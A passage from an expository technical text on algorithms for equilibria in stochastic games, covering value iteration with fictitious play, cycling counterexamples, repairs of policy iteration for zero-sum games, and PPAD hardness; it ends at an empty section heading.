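With a fixed number of periods, the selection rule does not have to be continuous. Kearns and colleagues prove by induction on the number of periods that FiniteVI still produces an equilibrium from every starting state.

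With one period left, the players use an equilibrium of the stage game, and no periods follow. Now suppose the strategies for t − 1 periods form an equilibrium from every state, and consider a game of t periods. By assumption, no player can gain by deviating after the first period. The values that FiniteVI places in the first period's stage games are what the players will receive from the later strategies, so the stage-game payoffs equal the players' total payoffs over the t periods. The players use an equilibrium of that stage game, so no one gains by deviating in the first period either.

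This argument does not involve comparing the solutions of two different stage games, so it holds without unique payoffs or continuity. The rule could even vary by state or period. The paper treats two players, but the same induction works for any number. The running time is proportional to the number of periods and to the square of the number of states.

Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm for games with too many states to list. For each joint action, it samples some next states, calls itself on each of them with one fewer period remaining, and averages the results. The number of samples required depends on the length of the game, the number of actions and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states. The running time grows exponentially with the length of the game. The algorithm tolerates sampling errors because an exact equilibrium for slightly wrong payoffs is an approximate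 equilibrium for the true ones. But all players must use the same run of the algorithm, because two runs with slightly different samples could select different equilibria, and if players follow strategies from different equilibria, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

The theorem implies that if no state can occur twice, VI-FP needs as many rounds to reach exact values as there are states on the longest path to the end of the game. The values at the end states must be correct from the start, and the rule must always return the same equilibrium for the same payoffs, but the other starting values and the discount factor do not matter. In a best-of-seven match, for example, no score recurs because every game adds a win to one side. After one round, the values are exact at every score from which the match must end with the next game. After two rounds they are exact wherever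 at most two games remain, and after seven they are exact everywhere. A program that works backwards from the end solves each stage game only once, which for this match means 16 stage games, compared with 112 in seven full rounds.

The resulting strategies are stationary because the state determines how far play has advanced. If a player can still gain up to η by deviating in each stage game after the inner loop, and the longest path has L states, the total gain from deviating is at most Lη, even without discounting. The corresponding bound for a discounted game that can go on forever is η/(1 − γ).

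Another consequence concerns discounted games on which the values never settle. Run FiniteVI with discounting for T periods, and let the players do anything afterwards. No deviation gains in the first T periods. If the possible rewards span a range of width D, later rewards can differ by at most D per period, so the total gain from deviating is at most

DγᵀΣγᵏ = Dγᵀ/(1 − γ), with the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, …

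With D = 1, keeping the gain to at most 0.01 takes 66 periods at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. So every discounted game has an easily described ε-equilibrium, which the algorithm can compute if the inner loop solves the stage games.

A drawback is that the strategies depend on time, so a program has to store T mixed actions for every state and player. The guarantee also applies only at the start of play. As period T approaches, the arbitrary behaviour after it matters more, and deviating can become worthwhile. If players tried to avoid this by always acting as if T periods remained, they would be using the last round's strategies in every period, as VI-FP does, and the guarantee would no longer follow from the induction.

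### A bound for the last round's strategies

The factor of 2 in the stopping bound quoted earlier for discounted games comes from two separate errors. To derive it, let V be the values before the last local update, W the values after it, and δ the largest change. Let π be the strategies from the last round, and suppose for now that they solve the stage games exactly.

Start with what a player really gets. The true payoffs U of the strategies π satisfy U = r^π + γP^πU, whereas the update computed W = r^π + γP^πV. Subtracting gives U − W = γP^π(U − V). If x is the largest difference between U and W, then U and V differ by at most x + δ. Hence x ≤ γ(x + δ), which gives

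x ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

Now let B be the player's best possible values when the others follow π. At each state, B is the maximum over the player's actions of the reward plus γ times the expected B of the next state. W is the same maximum with V in place of B, because the player's action in a stage-game equilibrium is a best response. Taking a maximum cannot enlarge a difference, so the same calculation shows that B and W also differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ).

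The true payoffs can lie below W by this amount while the best possible ones lie above W by the same amount. The gain from deviating, B − U, is therefore at most

2γδ/(1 − γ).

A game with one active player shows why the factor of 2, which Zinkevich and colleagues omit, is necessary. The player starts in a state with no reward and chooses to enter either a good state, which gives a reward of 0.01 in every period forever, or a bad state, which gives −0.01 in every period forever. All values start at zero, so the two choices look equal. Suppose the rule picks the bad state. After one round, the good state's value is 0.01, the bad state's is −0.01 and the starting state's is 0, so no value has changed by more than δ = 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the chosen strategy is worth −0.09 and the other is worth 0.09, so the player could gain 0.18 by switching. This equals 2γδ/(1 − γ), while the formula without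 the 2 gives 0.09.

The smaller constant is correct if all of a player's values move in the same direction. More precisely, if the changes in a player's values in the last round all lie between m and M, the same argument bounds that player's gain by γ(M − m)/(1 − γ). A program can therefore stop once each player's values are changing by nearly the same amount in every state, even if that amount is large. Adding the same constant to every state's value doesn't affect anyone's choice of action. If the inner loop leaves gains of up to η, the bound rises by η/(1 − γ).

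When γ = 1, the bound gives a guarantee only if every joint action ends the game with probability at least some s > 0. In that case, the argument holds with 1 − s in place of γ, and the bound becomes 2(1 − s)δ/s.

### Stage games with a common optimum or a saddle point

Some general-sum games still have one of two kinds of equilibrium with a unique payoff, a global optimum or a saddle point. Hu and Wellman used these two cases in 2003 to prove that their learning algorithm, Nash-Q, converges. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a global optimum as a strategy profile that gives every player the highest possible payoff, and a saddle point as an equilibrium in which a deviation by any player makes all the others better off. The proof requires one of these two conditions to hold in the stage games that arise during the run, because the updates don't use the true values until the end.

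With a global optimum, a player's new value is the largest entry in that player's payoff table, and the contraction proof for a single player applies. With a saddle point, the player's payoff is again guaranteed because nothing the others do can lower it, so Step 1 of Shapley's proof works for any number of players.

A stage game can satisfy both conditions with different payoffs, and the price-war game does. Both firms undercutting is a saddle point at every non-negative value of the calm state. Each firm gets 1, and would get 3 if its rival held. If the calm state is worth at least 10/9, both firms holding is also a global optimum. An algorithm that always picks the saddle point converges to 1. One that starts at 10/9 or above and always picks the global optimum converges to 20. An algorithm that switches between the two is not guaranteed to converge, which is why, as Ganzfried and Sandholm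 note, using Nash-Q requires knowing in advance which case applies.

Most games with conflicting interests meet neither condition. Suppose two firms choose a technical standard. Each earns nothing if they choose differently. If they agree, the firm whose standard they adopt earns 2 and the other earns 1. No outcome is best for both firms, so there is no global optimum. None of the three equilibria is a saddle point, because in each one a firm can lose when its rival deviates. In the two equilibria where the firms agree, its payoff falls to zero. In the mixed equilibrium, its expected payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if the rival always chooses its own standard. Even if the first round's stage games satisfy a condition, later updates can produce stage games that do not.

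The global-optimum condition holds most clearly in team games, where all players receive the same payoff. The joint action with the highest common payoff is always an equilibrium, and selecting it in every state makes the algorithm ordinary value iteration, with the team acting as one player. Ganzfried and Sandholm cite learning algorithms that also converge to the best equilibrium of a team game.

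The rule for selecting an equilibrium still affects the result. Suppose two players in a one-state team game each receive 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If fictitious play starts with both players choosing B, they keep choosing B. A rule that depends on the current value could prevent convergence. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, choosing A forever is worth 100 and choosing B forever is worth 10. If the rule picks A when the current value is at most 50 and B when it is above 50, the value rises towards 100 until it passes 50, then falls towards 10 until it drops below 50, and the cycle repeats forever.

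### Zero-sum games made of pairs

Another class allows many players with opposed interests, as long as they interact in pairs. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, place the players on a network. In each state, a player's reward is a sum of terms, one for each neighbour, that depend only on the actions of the player and that neighbour. All players' rewards add up to zero. One-shot games of this form are called zero-sum polymatrix games, and linear programming can solve them efficiently, unlike three-player zero-sum games in general.

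Pairwise rewards alone do not ensure that the stage payoffs split into pairs, because those payoffs also include continuation values. If the next state depended on a combination of three players' actions, the split would fail. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar prove exactly when the payoffs split for every possible set of values. Every two-player game qualifies. With more players, the transition probabilities must be a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, and only players who are linked to everyone else can have such a term. It is as if a lottery picked one of these players in every period, and the next state depended only on that player's action. If no player is linked to all the others, the actions cannot influence the transitions. An independent preprint had reached similar conclusions for a narrower case, in which a single player controls the transitions in each state.

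In these games, the stage games are still easy to solve, as in the two-player case, but their equilibrium payoffs need not be unique. Suppose player 1 must pay one unit to either player 2 or player 3. The payments form a zero-sum polymatrix game. Player 1 loses one unit either way, so either choice is an equilibrium, but the two choices give players 2 and 3 different payoffs. The payoffs picked by a selection rule can therefore again jump when the values change slightly, and Shapley's contraction argument fails.

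Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar therefore use value iteration to compute equilibria in time-dependent strategies, relying on the induction of Kearns and colleagues. They bound the number of iterations their methods need, and for one method this number grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. They also prove that stationary equilibria in this class of games are hard to compute, even under a weaker, correlated notion of equilibrium.

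Their survey of earlier results also helps to show when the inner loop of VI-FP converges. Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, two-player games where one player has only two actions, zero-sum polymatrix games, and potential games with any number of players. In a potential game, whenever one player changes action, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Team games are the simplest example. Convergence of the inner loop does not guarantee convergence of the outer loop, though. The technical-standards game is also a potential game, but it meets neither of Hu and Wellman's conditions.

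### Average rewards and uncertain transitions

Recent work extends the same conditions to games without discounting. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) studies players who care about their long-run average reward and know only a set that contains the transition probabilities. Each player judges a strategy by the worst probabilities in the set. The game is therefore not zero-sum even when two players have exactly opposed rewards, because the probabilities that are worst for one player are usually not the worst for the other. Roch and Wang construct a game of this kind, with three states and two actions, that has no stationary equilibrium. They therefore assume for their algorithms that every state can eventually be reached from every other, whatever the players do.

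Roch and Wang's robust Nash iteration is VI-FP with γ = 1, a general-purpose equilibrium solver for the stage games, and worst-case expectations for the next state's value. If a player earns g per period on average, all of that player's values eventually rise by g in every round, so the algorithm stops when each player's values change by the same amount at every state. Roch and Wang prove that if the algorithm stops, its strategies are an equilibrium. Their convergence theorem also requires the stage games at every state to have a global optimum or a saddle point.

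This theorem needs two corrections. The paper defines a saddle point as a profile from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Every equilibrium meets that definition, so the condition would exclude none of them. The proof uses the stronger property that a player does not lose when the others deviate, as in Hu and Wellman's definition.

The other problem concerns the contraction. Without discounting, differences between states' values can shrink only when different states can lead to the same next state, so that their values depend partly on the same future payoffs. Roch and Wang infer the contraction from the assumption that every state can reach every other, but it does not follow. One counterexample is a game that alternates between two states, where each player has one action and receives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Starting from zero, the values are (1, 0), (1, 1),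 (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The gap between the states alternates between 1 and 0, although the correct gap is one half, so the algorithm never stops. The usual remedy is to let the game stay in its current state with some fixed probability in each period, which breaks the alternation and leaves the long-run averages unchanged.

Roch and Wang give a second algorithm that does not need to solve stage games. It gradually adjusts the strategies to reduce a measure of the players' incentives to deviate. They prove only that it approaches a point where small adjustments no longer reduce this measure, and such a point may not be an equilibrium.

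### If PI-FP converges

If the strategies in PI-FP converge, they form an equilibrium, even without discounting. The theorem mentioned above establishes this for any number of players, however their interests relate. Ganzfried and Sandholm do not prove that the strategies converge, and global updates cycle on some games. The theorem also has a more direct proof than theirs.

Suppose PI-FP has reached strategies π that the next round leaves unchanged, and let V be the values from the global update. The update evaluates π from scratch, so V gives the players' true payoffs under π. Since the next round returns π, π is an equilibrium of the stage games built from V. In a discounted game, these two conditions make π a stationary equilibrium.

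At γ = 1 one more step is necessary. Fix the other players' strategies and let player i switch to any other policy μ. By the stage-game equilibrium, no action has a higher payoff than V, so for player i

V ≥ r^μ + P^μV.

Substituting this inequality into itself n − 1 times gives

V ≥ (expected rewards of μ over n periods) + (P^μ)ⁿV.

If V is non-negative everywhere, the inequality still holds without its last term, so V is at least as large as the expected total reward from μ over any number n of periods. Letting n grow shows that μ cannot earn more than V in total. Player i therefore has no profitable deviation, and neither does any other player.

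The argument assumes that total payoffs are finite and that V is non-negative. Ganzfried and Sandholm ensure this by requiring every state to have an action with a non-negative reward and by taking the smallest non-negative solution in the global update. Their poker tournament meets these requirements because players receive nothing until they collect a prize. The leave-or-wait example violates the second assumption because V = −1, which makes the dropped term negative.

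VI-FP lacks only the fresh evaluation. When every unfinished state of the tournament starts with a value of $100, the inequality for V still holds and correctly implies that no deviation earns more than $100, but V does not equal the players' actual payoffs.

The proof also assumes that the strategies stop changing completely. If they only approach a limit, the proof requires their values to approach the values of the limiting strategies. This always holds in a discounted game, but it can fail without discounting. For example, suppose the nth strategies in a sequence end the game with probability 1/n per period, and the prize for ending it is 1. Their value is 1 for every n, but the limiting strategies never end the game, so their value is 0. This cannot happen if the limiting strategies are certain to end the game eventually from every state.

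Finally, fictitious play solves the stage games only approximately. If a player can still gain up to η by deviating in each stage game, every substitution in the proof adds another η. The player's total gain is then at most η times the expected length of the game under the deviation, so this bound is informative only when no player can make the game last very long.

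## Games on which the iteration fails

The algorithm can fail in three ways: the values never converge, the values converge but the resulting strategies are not an equilibrium, or fictitious play never solves one of the stage games. Each failure can occur in a game with only one or two states. With global updates, the values can cycle even in a two-player zero-sum game.

### A two-state game in which the values cycle

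In a game by Zinkevich and colleagues, player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 decides in state 2. Each can either keep the game in the current state or move it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
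| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game has no stationary equilibrium without randomisation. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because player 1 then receives a reward of 3 in every period in state 2. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back, because each return to state 1 earns player 2 another 3. But if player 2 sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending and prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 earns nothing in state 1 and prefers to keep. Each player strictly prefers one action whenever the other does not randomise, so both must randomise in a stationary equilibrium.

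A player randomises only when both actions are worth the same. For player 1, always keeping is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4, so V₁(1) = 4. Sending is worth ¾V₁(2), which must also equal 4, so V₁(2) = 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability q, then

V₁(2) = (1 − q)(3 + ¾ × 16/3) + q(¾ × 4) = 7 − 4q,

which gives q = 5/12. Player 2's indifference likewise requires V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. If player 1 sends with probability p, then

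V₂(1) = (1 − p)(¾ × 16/3) + p(3 + ¾ × 4) = 4 + 2p,

so p = 2/3. These two probabilities form the only stationary equilibrium.

Local updates starting from zero do not find it. Solving a stage game here only means picking the better of one player's two actions. The first seven rounds are as follows.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | New V₁(1), V₁(2) | New V₂(1), V₂(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | 1, 3 | 0, 1 |
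| 2 | send | keep | 2.25, 5.25 | 3.75, 1.75 |
| 3 | send | send | 3.94, 1.69 | 4.31, 2.81 |
| 4 | keep | send | 3.95, 2.95 | 3.23, 3.23 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 3.96, 5.21 | 2.43, 3.43 |
| 6 | keep | keep | 3.97, 6.91 | 1.82, 3.57 |
| 7 | send | keep | 5.18, 8.18 | 5.68, 3.68 |

The choices in rounds 3 to 7 then repeat forever. A player sends when the other state is worth at least 4/3 more than the current one, since three quarters of that difference makes up for the reward of 1 from keeping. The choices therefore depend only on the differences V₁(2) − V₁(1) and V₂(1) − V₂(2). Whenever player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, the update sets these differences to 3 and 2, whatever the earlier values were. This happens in rounds 2 and 7, so the choices after round 7 are the same as those after round 2.

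No selection rule can prevent this, because no comparison in the run is a tie. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that values that start at zero do not converge to the equilibrium values under any rule. For the rule that maximises the players' total payoff, they prove the same for every starting point. In this game, other starting values lead into the same five-round cycle unless a tie occurs on the way and the rule randomises.

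Averaging over the cycle doesn't help either. Player 1 sends in two of the five rounds, but in equilibrium it sends two thirds of the time. The value of state 1 to player 1 eventually moves between 5.19 and 6.82, although its equilibrium value is 4. Running the deviation check after every round and keeping the best strategies doesn't find an equilibrium either. When player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 2 can gain 1.14 by switching. In all the other rounds, some player can gain at least 4.

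Kearns and colleagues had already announced a counterexample for discounted games in 2000. The iteration fails on their game under every fixed selection rule, and in infinitely many rounds the current strategies are not even an approximate equilibrium. Their conference paper states these two properties but leaves the game itself to a longer version. The two-state game has both properties when the values start at zero. Such cycles also occur in some randomly generated games.

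### Why the action values are not enough

The cycle points to a more basic problem with choosing strategies from stage-game payoffs alone. In the equilibrium of the two-state game, both of player 2's actions in state 2 are worth 4 to player 2, so every mixture of them is an equilibrium of that state's stage game. But the equilibrium of the full game also requires player 1 to be indifferent in state 1. Only sending with probability 5/12 achieves this, and that requirement can't be derived from the stage game in state 2.

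If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and player 1's reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, then player 1 is indifferent when V₁(2) = 5, which requires player 2 to send with probability 1/2. All the action values (the stage-game payoffs Q) are the same as before the change. For player 1, sending is worth 0.25 + ¾ × 5 = 4, and player 2's keeping is worth 3.25 + ¾ × 5 = 7. A selection rule that uses only these values must return the same mixture in both games, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

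Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game in a family they call NoSDE games, another game has the same equilibrium action values but a different equilibrium. NoSDE games have two players, two states, deterministic transitions and at most two actions per player in each state. Only one player has a choice in each state, and no stationary equilibrium exists without randomisation. The state values also differ between the two games (16/3 and 5 in the example), so a rule that used both action values and state values might avoid the problem. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this possibility but do not pursue it.

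Another way to avoid the failure is to let the strategies depend on earlier rounds. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, place a separate learning rule in each state and let it take one step per round instead of solving the stage game. They tried six learning rules on the two-state game. With all six, the average action values approached their equilibrium levels, but with four of them player 1's average strategy converged to the wrong mixture, an outcome the theorem allows.

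The other two rules reached the equilibrium in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3. One, optimistic multiplicative weights, gives the most recent action values extra weight. In the standard theory, the rule counts these values twice, but in this game the current strategies converged only when it counted them at least three times. The other is a variant of regret matching that ignores negative regrets. Kash and colleagues prove convergence for Markov decision processes and some extensions of them, but not for games like this one, so these two rules have only been shown to work here by experiment.

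### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues also propose keeping the algorithm but interpreting its output as a cyclic equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players cycle through a fixed list of stationary strategies, one per period, and no player can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. Flesch, Vrieze and Thuijsman (1997) had already studied equilibria of this kind in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*.

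To obtain an equilibrium from value iteration, the players use the strategies of the last few rounds in reverse order. The reversal is necessary because the previous round's values serve as the next period's values in each round's calculation. In the two-state game, only player 1 sends in the first period, neither player sends in the second and third, only player 2 sends in the fourth, and both send in the fifth. The limiting values of the five rounds are the payoffs from following this list, and each action is the best one given the next period's values, so by the one-shot deviation principle no player can gain by deviating.

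The method also works when the values repeat only approximately. Suppose the values after rounds T and T − k differ by at most ε. If the players cycle through the strategies of the last k rounds, no player can gain more than

2γε/(1 − γᵏ).

With k = 1, this is the stopping bound for stationary strategies, and the published version again omits the factor of 2. In a discounted game, the values stay within a bounded range, so two rounds must eventually have almost equal values. So if the inner loop solves the stage games exactly, the algorithm eventually produces an approximate cyclic equilibrium for any number of players. The argument does not give a practical limit on the number of rounds or the length of the cycle.

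The cycle can be very long when γ is close to 1. In another example by Zinkevich and colleagues, players A and B take turns, and each can quit or send the turn to the other. If A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. Both prefer that B quits, but B also benefits from delay because discounting makes the loss smaller. The cycle consists of 4 strategy profiles at γ = 2/3, 8 at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999. In the longest of these cycles, both players send in all but three profiles. A will wait for B to quit as long as the discounted reward of 2 is worth more than 1 now, so the cycle's length grows roughly as 0.69/(1 − γ).

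A cyclic equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the discounted game, and its guarantee holds indefinitely, unlike that of a finite-horizon strategy. But the players must share a clock, because their strategies depend on the time as well as the state. The payoffs can also be very different from those of a stationary equilibrium, so the cycle can't be used as an approximation to one. In the two-state game, player 1 gets at least 5.19 from state 1 at every point in the cycle, compared with 4 in the stationary equilibrium.

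### Fixed points that are not equilibria

In undiscounted games, the values can converge without the strategies forming an equilibrium. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker tournament example, VI-FP with starting values of $100 stops at strategies where the players fold forever and never win a prize.

The failure comes from the second condition for a stationary equilibrium, that updating the values must leave them unchanged. When play moves forever among unfinished states and nobody receives a reward, this condition becomes V = γPV. If γ < 1, the only solution is zero. With γ = 0.99, for example, the guess of $100 would shrink by 1% per round and drop below the first prize of $50 after 69 rounds, after which it could no longer justify folding. If γ = 1, every constant is a solution, so the condition no longer connects the values to what the players receive.

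In the tournament, the mistake is easy to notice because three players cannot each win $100 when the prizes total $100. But a wrong fixed point can also look plausible. Suppose two players compete for prizes of $60 and $40, and each can continue or stop in every period. A player who stops alone takes $40 and leaves $60 to the other. If both stop, they get $50 each, and as long as both continue, they get nothing. If the iteration starts with a value of $50 for each player, the values add up to the total prize money. Continuing is then better than stopping whatever the other player does, since it gives $50 instead of $40 or $60 instead of $50. Both players continue, and the values stay at $50. But if both always continue, they never receive anything, and either could gain $40 by stopping.

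For a single player in a setting like the tournament's, value iteration avoids this if it starts from pessimistic values (no higher than the optimal ones). Raising the current values never lowers the updated ones, so values that start at or below the optimum can't overshoot it.

With several players, "pessimistic" has no clear meaning. Different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so there may be no single set of correct values to stay below. Higher guesses can also lower a player's updated value, because they can change what the others do. In the two-state game, all four values are higher after round 2 than after round 1, but updating the round 1 values makes state 2 worth 5.25 to player 1, while updating the round 2 values makes it worth 1.69. The run starts from zero, which is below both players' equilibrium values in both states, but after six rounds state 2 is worth 6.91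 to player 1, above the equilibrium value of 16/3.

Van der Wal (1981) points out in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming* that without a contraction, successive updates may fail to approach the true value, even with one player or in a zero-sum game. When they do approach it, the run generally does not show how close they are.

### A stage game that fictitious play does not solve

The remaining failure occurs in the inner loop. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley constructed a one-shot game with two players and three actions each on which fictitious play does not converge. In one version, each player picks a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 gets 1 if the numbers match, and player 2 gets 1 if their number comes right after player 1's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise, each player gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with probability 1/3.

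Suppose both players begin with 1 and keep their current number when there is a tie. Player 2 soon moves to 2 to be one ahead. Player 1 follows once 2 has become player 2's most frequent choice. Player 2 then moves to 3, and so on. The players go through the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1). The first nine pairs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 iterations. Each run is longer than the last because a new number has to make up a lead that has been growing. The ratio between successive runs approaches 1.47, the solution of x³ = x² + 1.

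Since the runs grow in proportion to the time already passed, the averages keep moving. Eventually, the share of iterations in which player 1 has chosen 1 swings between about 13% and 59%. At every point in this limiting cycle, at least one player could gain about 0.13 or more by deviating from the averages. If the inner loop stops only when every player's possible gain is smaller than this, it never finishes.

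Running fictitious play for a fixed number of iterations can hide its failure to converge. Consider a stochastic game in which the players repeat Shapley's game forever with γ = 0.9. The continuation value adds the same amount to all of a player's payoffs in the stage game, so it doesn't affect the best responses. Fictitious play therefore returns the same wrong averages in every round of the outer loop. The values converge and pass the outer stopping test, but some player could still gain at least 1.3 in the whole game by deviating. For comparison, the equilibrium is worth 10/3 to each player. The error would show up in the deviation check, or in the amount a player could still gain in the stage game after the inner loop ends. Solving the stage game's indifference conditions instead would avoid the error, because they make the equilibrium easy to find.

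### Global updates can cycle in zero-sum games

The failures described so far do not occur in discounted two-player zero-sum games, as long as the outer loop uses local updates. With global updates, as in the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, the iteration can fail even on these games.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved that the method converges under restrictive conditions. Van der Wal later showed that it can cycle in a game with a single state, apart from the one in which the game has ended. The following game has the same form. The row player chooses top or bottom, the column player chooses left or right, and γ = 3/4. The row player receives 3 for top and left, 6 for top and right, 2 for bottom and left, and 1 for bottom and right. After top and right, the game continues with probability 1/3, and otherwise it always continues. If V is the current value of the state, the stage game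 pays the row player

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 + 0.75V | 6 + 0.25V |
| Bottom | 2 + 0.75V | 1 + 0.75V |

Its equilibrium depends on V.

| Current value | Stage-game equilibrium | After a local update | After a global update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | top, left | 3 + 0.75V | 12 |
| Between 6 and 10 | top, right | 6 + 0.25V | 8 |
| Above 10 | bottom, right | 1 + 0.75V | 4 |

The true value is 8. Local updates from zero give 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73 and 7.93, and continue towards 8. Global updates from zero go to 12, then alternate between 4 and 12 forever. They find the true value only if V starts in the middle range, or if it starts on the boundary of that range and the tie between equilibria is broken favourably.

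Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, explains such cycles geometrically. The graph of the local update T against V consists of straight pieces. A global update extends the piece at the current V into a full line and jumps to the point where that line equals V. This is Newton's method for solving V = T(V). With a single player who maximises rewards, T is the highest of several straight lines, so its slope can only increase with V. The line at the current V therefore never lies above T, and after the first step the values approach the solution from below. In a game, T combines maximising and minimising, so its slope can both rise and fall. Here the slope is 0.75, then 0.25, then 0.75 again as V increases, and each jump from one outer piece overshoots the solution and lands on the other.

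### Repairs for zero-sum games

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp had proposed a safer method in 1966. It takes one player's strategy from the stage games and computes the other player's best reply in the whole game. The resulting values are what the fixed strategy guarantees against any opponent, and each round improves that guarantee. In the example, the column player begins with left, and the row player's best reply makes the state worth 12. In the next stage game, the column player's optimal strategy is right. The row player's best reply is then top, which gives 8, and this is the solution.

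The drawback is that every round requires solving a Markov decision process instead of a linear system. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Zero-Sum Markov Games*, cite a result that the number of these problems can grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). They say it is a longstanding open question whether the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, which requires less computation, converges for a broad class of games.

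In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski tried to keep the method that takes less computation by shortening its steps. Their algorithm measures the error as the sum of (T(V) − V)² over all states. It moves from the old values towards the global update, trying smaller and smaller fractions of the full step until the error falls enough. In the example, the full step from 12 to 4 leaves the error unchanged, so the algorithm rejects it. If it then tries half the step, it reaches 8.

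Filar and Tolwinski published a proof that the algorithm always converges, but Badger and colleagues found a gap in it. The error has kinks at values where a stage game has several solutions, and at a kink, steps of any length may increase the error. Their counterexample has three states and γ = 0.6. In the first state, the minimising player chooses between a state that pays −1/2 forever and one that pays 1/2 forever. With all values at zero, the two choices look equal. If the algorithm picks the second, taking a fraction α of the full step changes the error from 1 to about 1 + 0.12α + 1.13α². This is above 1 for every positive α, so the search for an acceptable step never ends. Only one player has a choice in this game, so the proof fails even for a Markov decision process. A second example covers the starting values that the original theorem assumes.

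Badger and colleagues propose a replacement called residual conditioned policy iteration. It computes the global update but accepts the new values only if their residual, the largest change that another local update would make at any state, is at most γ times the old residual. Otherwise it either improves the new values with a limited number of local updates or discards them and makes one local update from the old values. The residual therefore shrinks by at least this factor in every round, as in value iteration, so the algorithm cannot cycle. In the example, the simplest version accepts the jump from 0 to 12 but rejects the one from 12 to 4. It makes a local update to 10 instead and reaches 8 at most two rounds later.

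The safeguard added almost no running time in their tests. On random zero-sum games with 200 to 1,000 states, the new algorithm and the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak both had a median running time of 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. However, the older method got stuck in cycles on some inventory problems with uncertain transition probabilities, which have the same mathematical structure as zero-sum stochastic games.

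A more recent fix changes the stage games instead of the steps. Li (2026), in *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, adds a curved penalty on each player's mixed action, so that the solution changes smoothly with the values, without kinks. Newton's method then converges very quickly once it is close to the solution of the penalised game. The weight of the penalty shrinks from round to round, which leads the strategies to an equilibrium of the original game. No round requires solving a Markov decision process. Li proves that the number of rounds needed for accuracy ε is at most proportional to log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)². This guarantee is weaker than the one for value iteration, which has 1 − γ in place of (1 − γ)².

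All these repairs depend on a zero-sum stage game having a single value, which changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. They do not carry over to general-sum games. In the two-state game, for example, global updates starting from zero cycle through all four combinations of keeping and sending. Falling back on local updates would not help, because those cycle too.

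## Complexity results and iterations that gain a guarantee

The failures above concern particular games and particular versions of the iteration, but almost certainly no algorithm can find a stationary equilibrium quickly in every game. An algorithm can still gain a guarantee if it computes a different kind of equilibrium, or if it keeps more information between rounds than one value per player and state.

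### The class PPAD

Fixed-point theorems show that a stationary equilibrium exists but give no quick way to find one. The complexity class PPAD contains search problems of this kind. Its standard problem, End of the Line, concerns a network of 2ⁿ points joined by arrows. At most one arrow enters each point and at most one leaves it, so the network consists of separate paths, loops and isolated points. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, and we know one point where a path begins. That path must end, and the task is to find its end or an endpoint of any other path. Following the path always works but may take about 2ⁿ steps.

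A problem is in PPAD if a procedure can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time, meaning in time at most a fixed power of the input size. It is PPAD-hard if every PPAD problem translates into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if both hold.

PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. An equilibrium always exists and the deviation check can confirm it quickly, so, as Deng and colleagues point out, finding one can be NP-hard only if NP = co-NP, which few researchers believe. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, which was still unproven in 2026 (Fortnow, *Open No More*). The evidence that they are hard is indirect. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) cites results that derive the hardness of PPAD from assumptions in cryptography.

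Solving a single stage game is already PPAD-hard. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players, and so is finding an ε-equilibrium with three or more when ε may shrink as the game grows. Exact equilibria are harder still to find with three players, because the conditions that make a player indifferent contain products of the other players' probabilities. The solutions to these conditions can be irrational even if all payoffs are whole numbers.

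No inner-loop solver can be fast on all stage games unless PPAD problems are easy. This limit concerns how solving time grows with the size of the stage game. If every state has three players with three actions each, even a search over a fine grid of mixed actions takes bounded time per state. A game with many states but small stage games might still be easy to solve if the outer loop converged quickly.

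### Hardness for whole stochastic games

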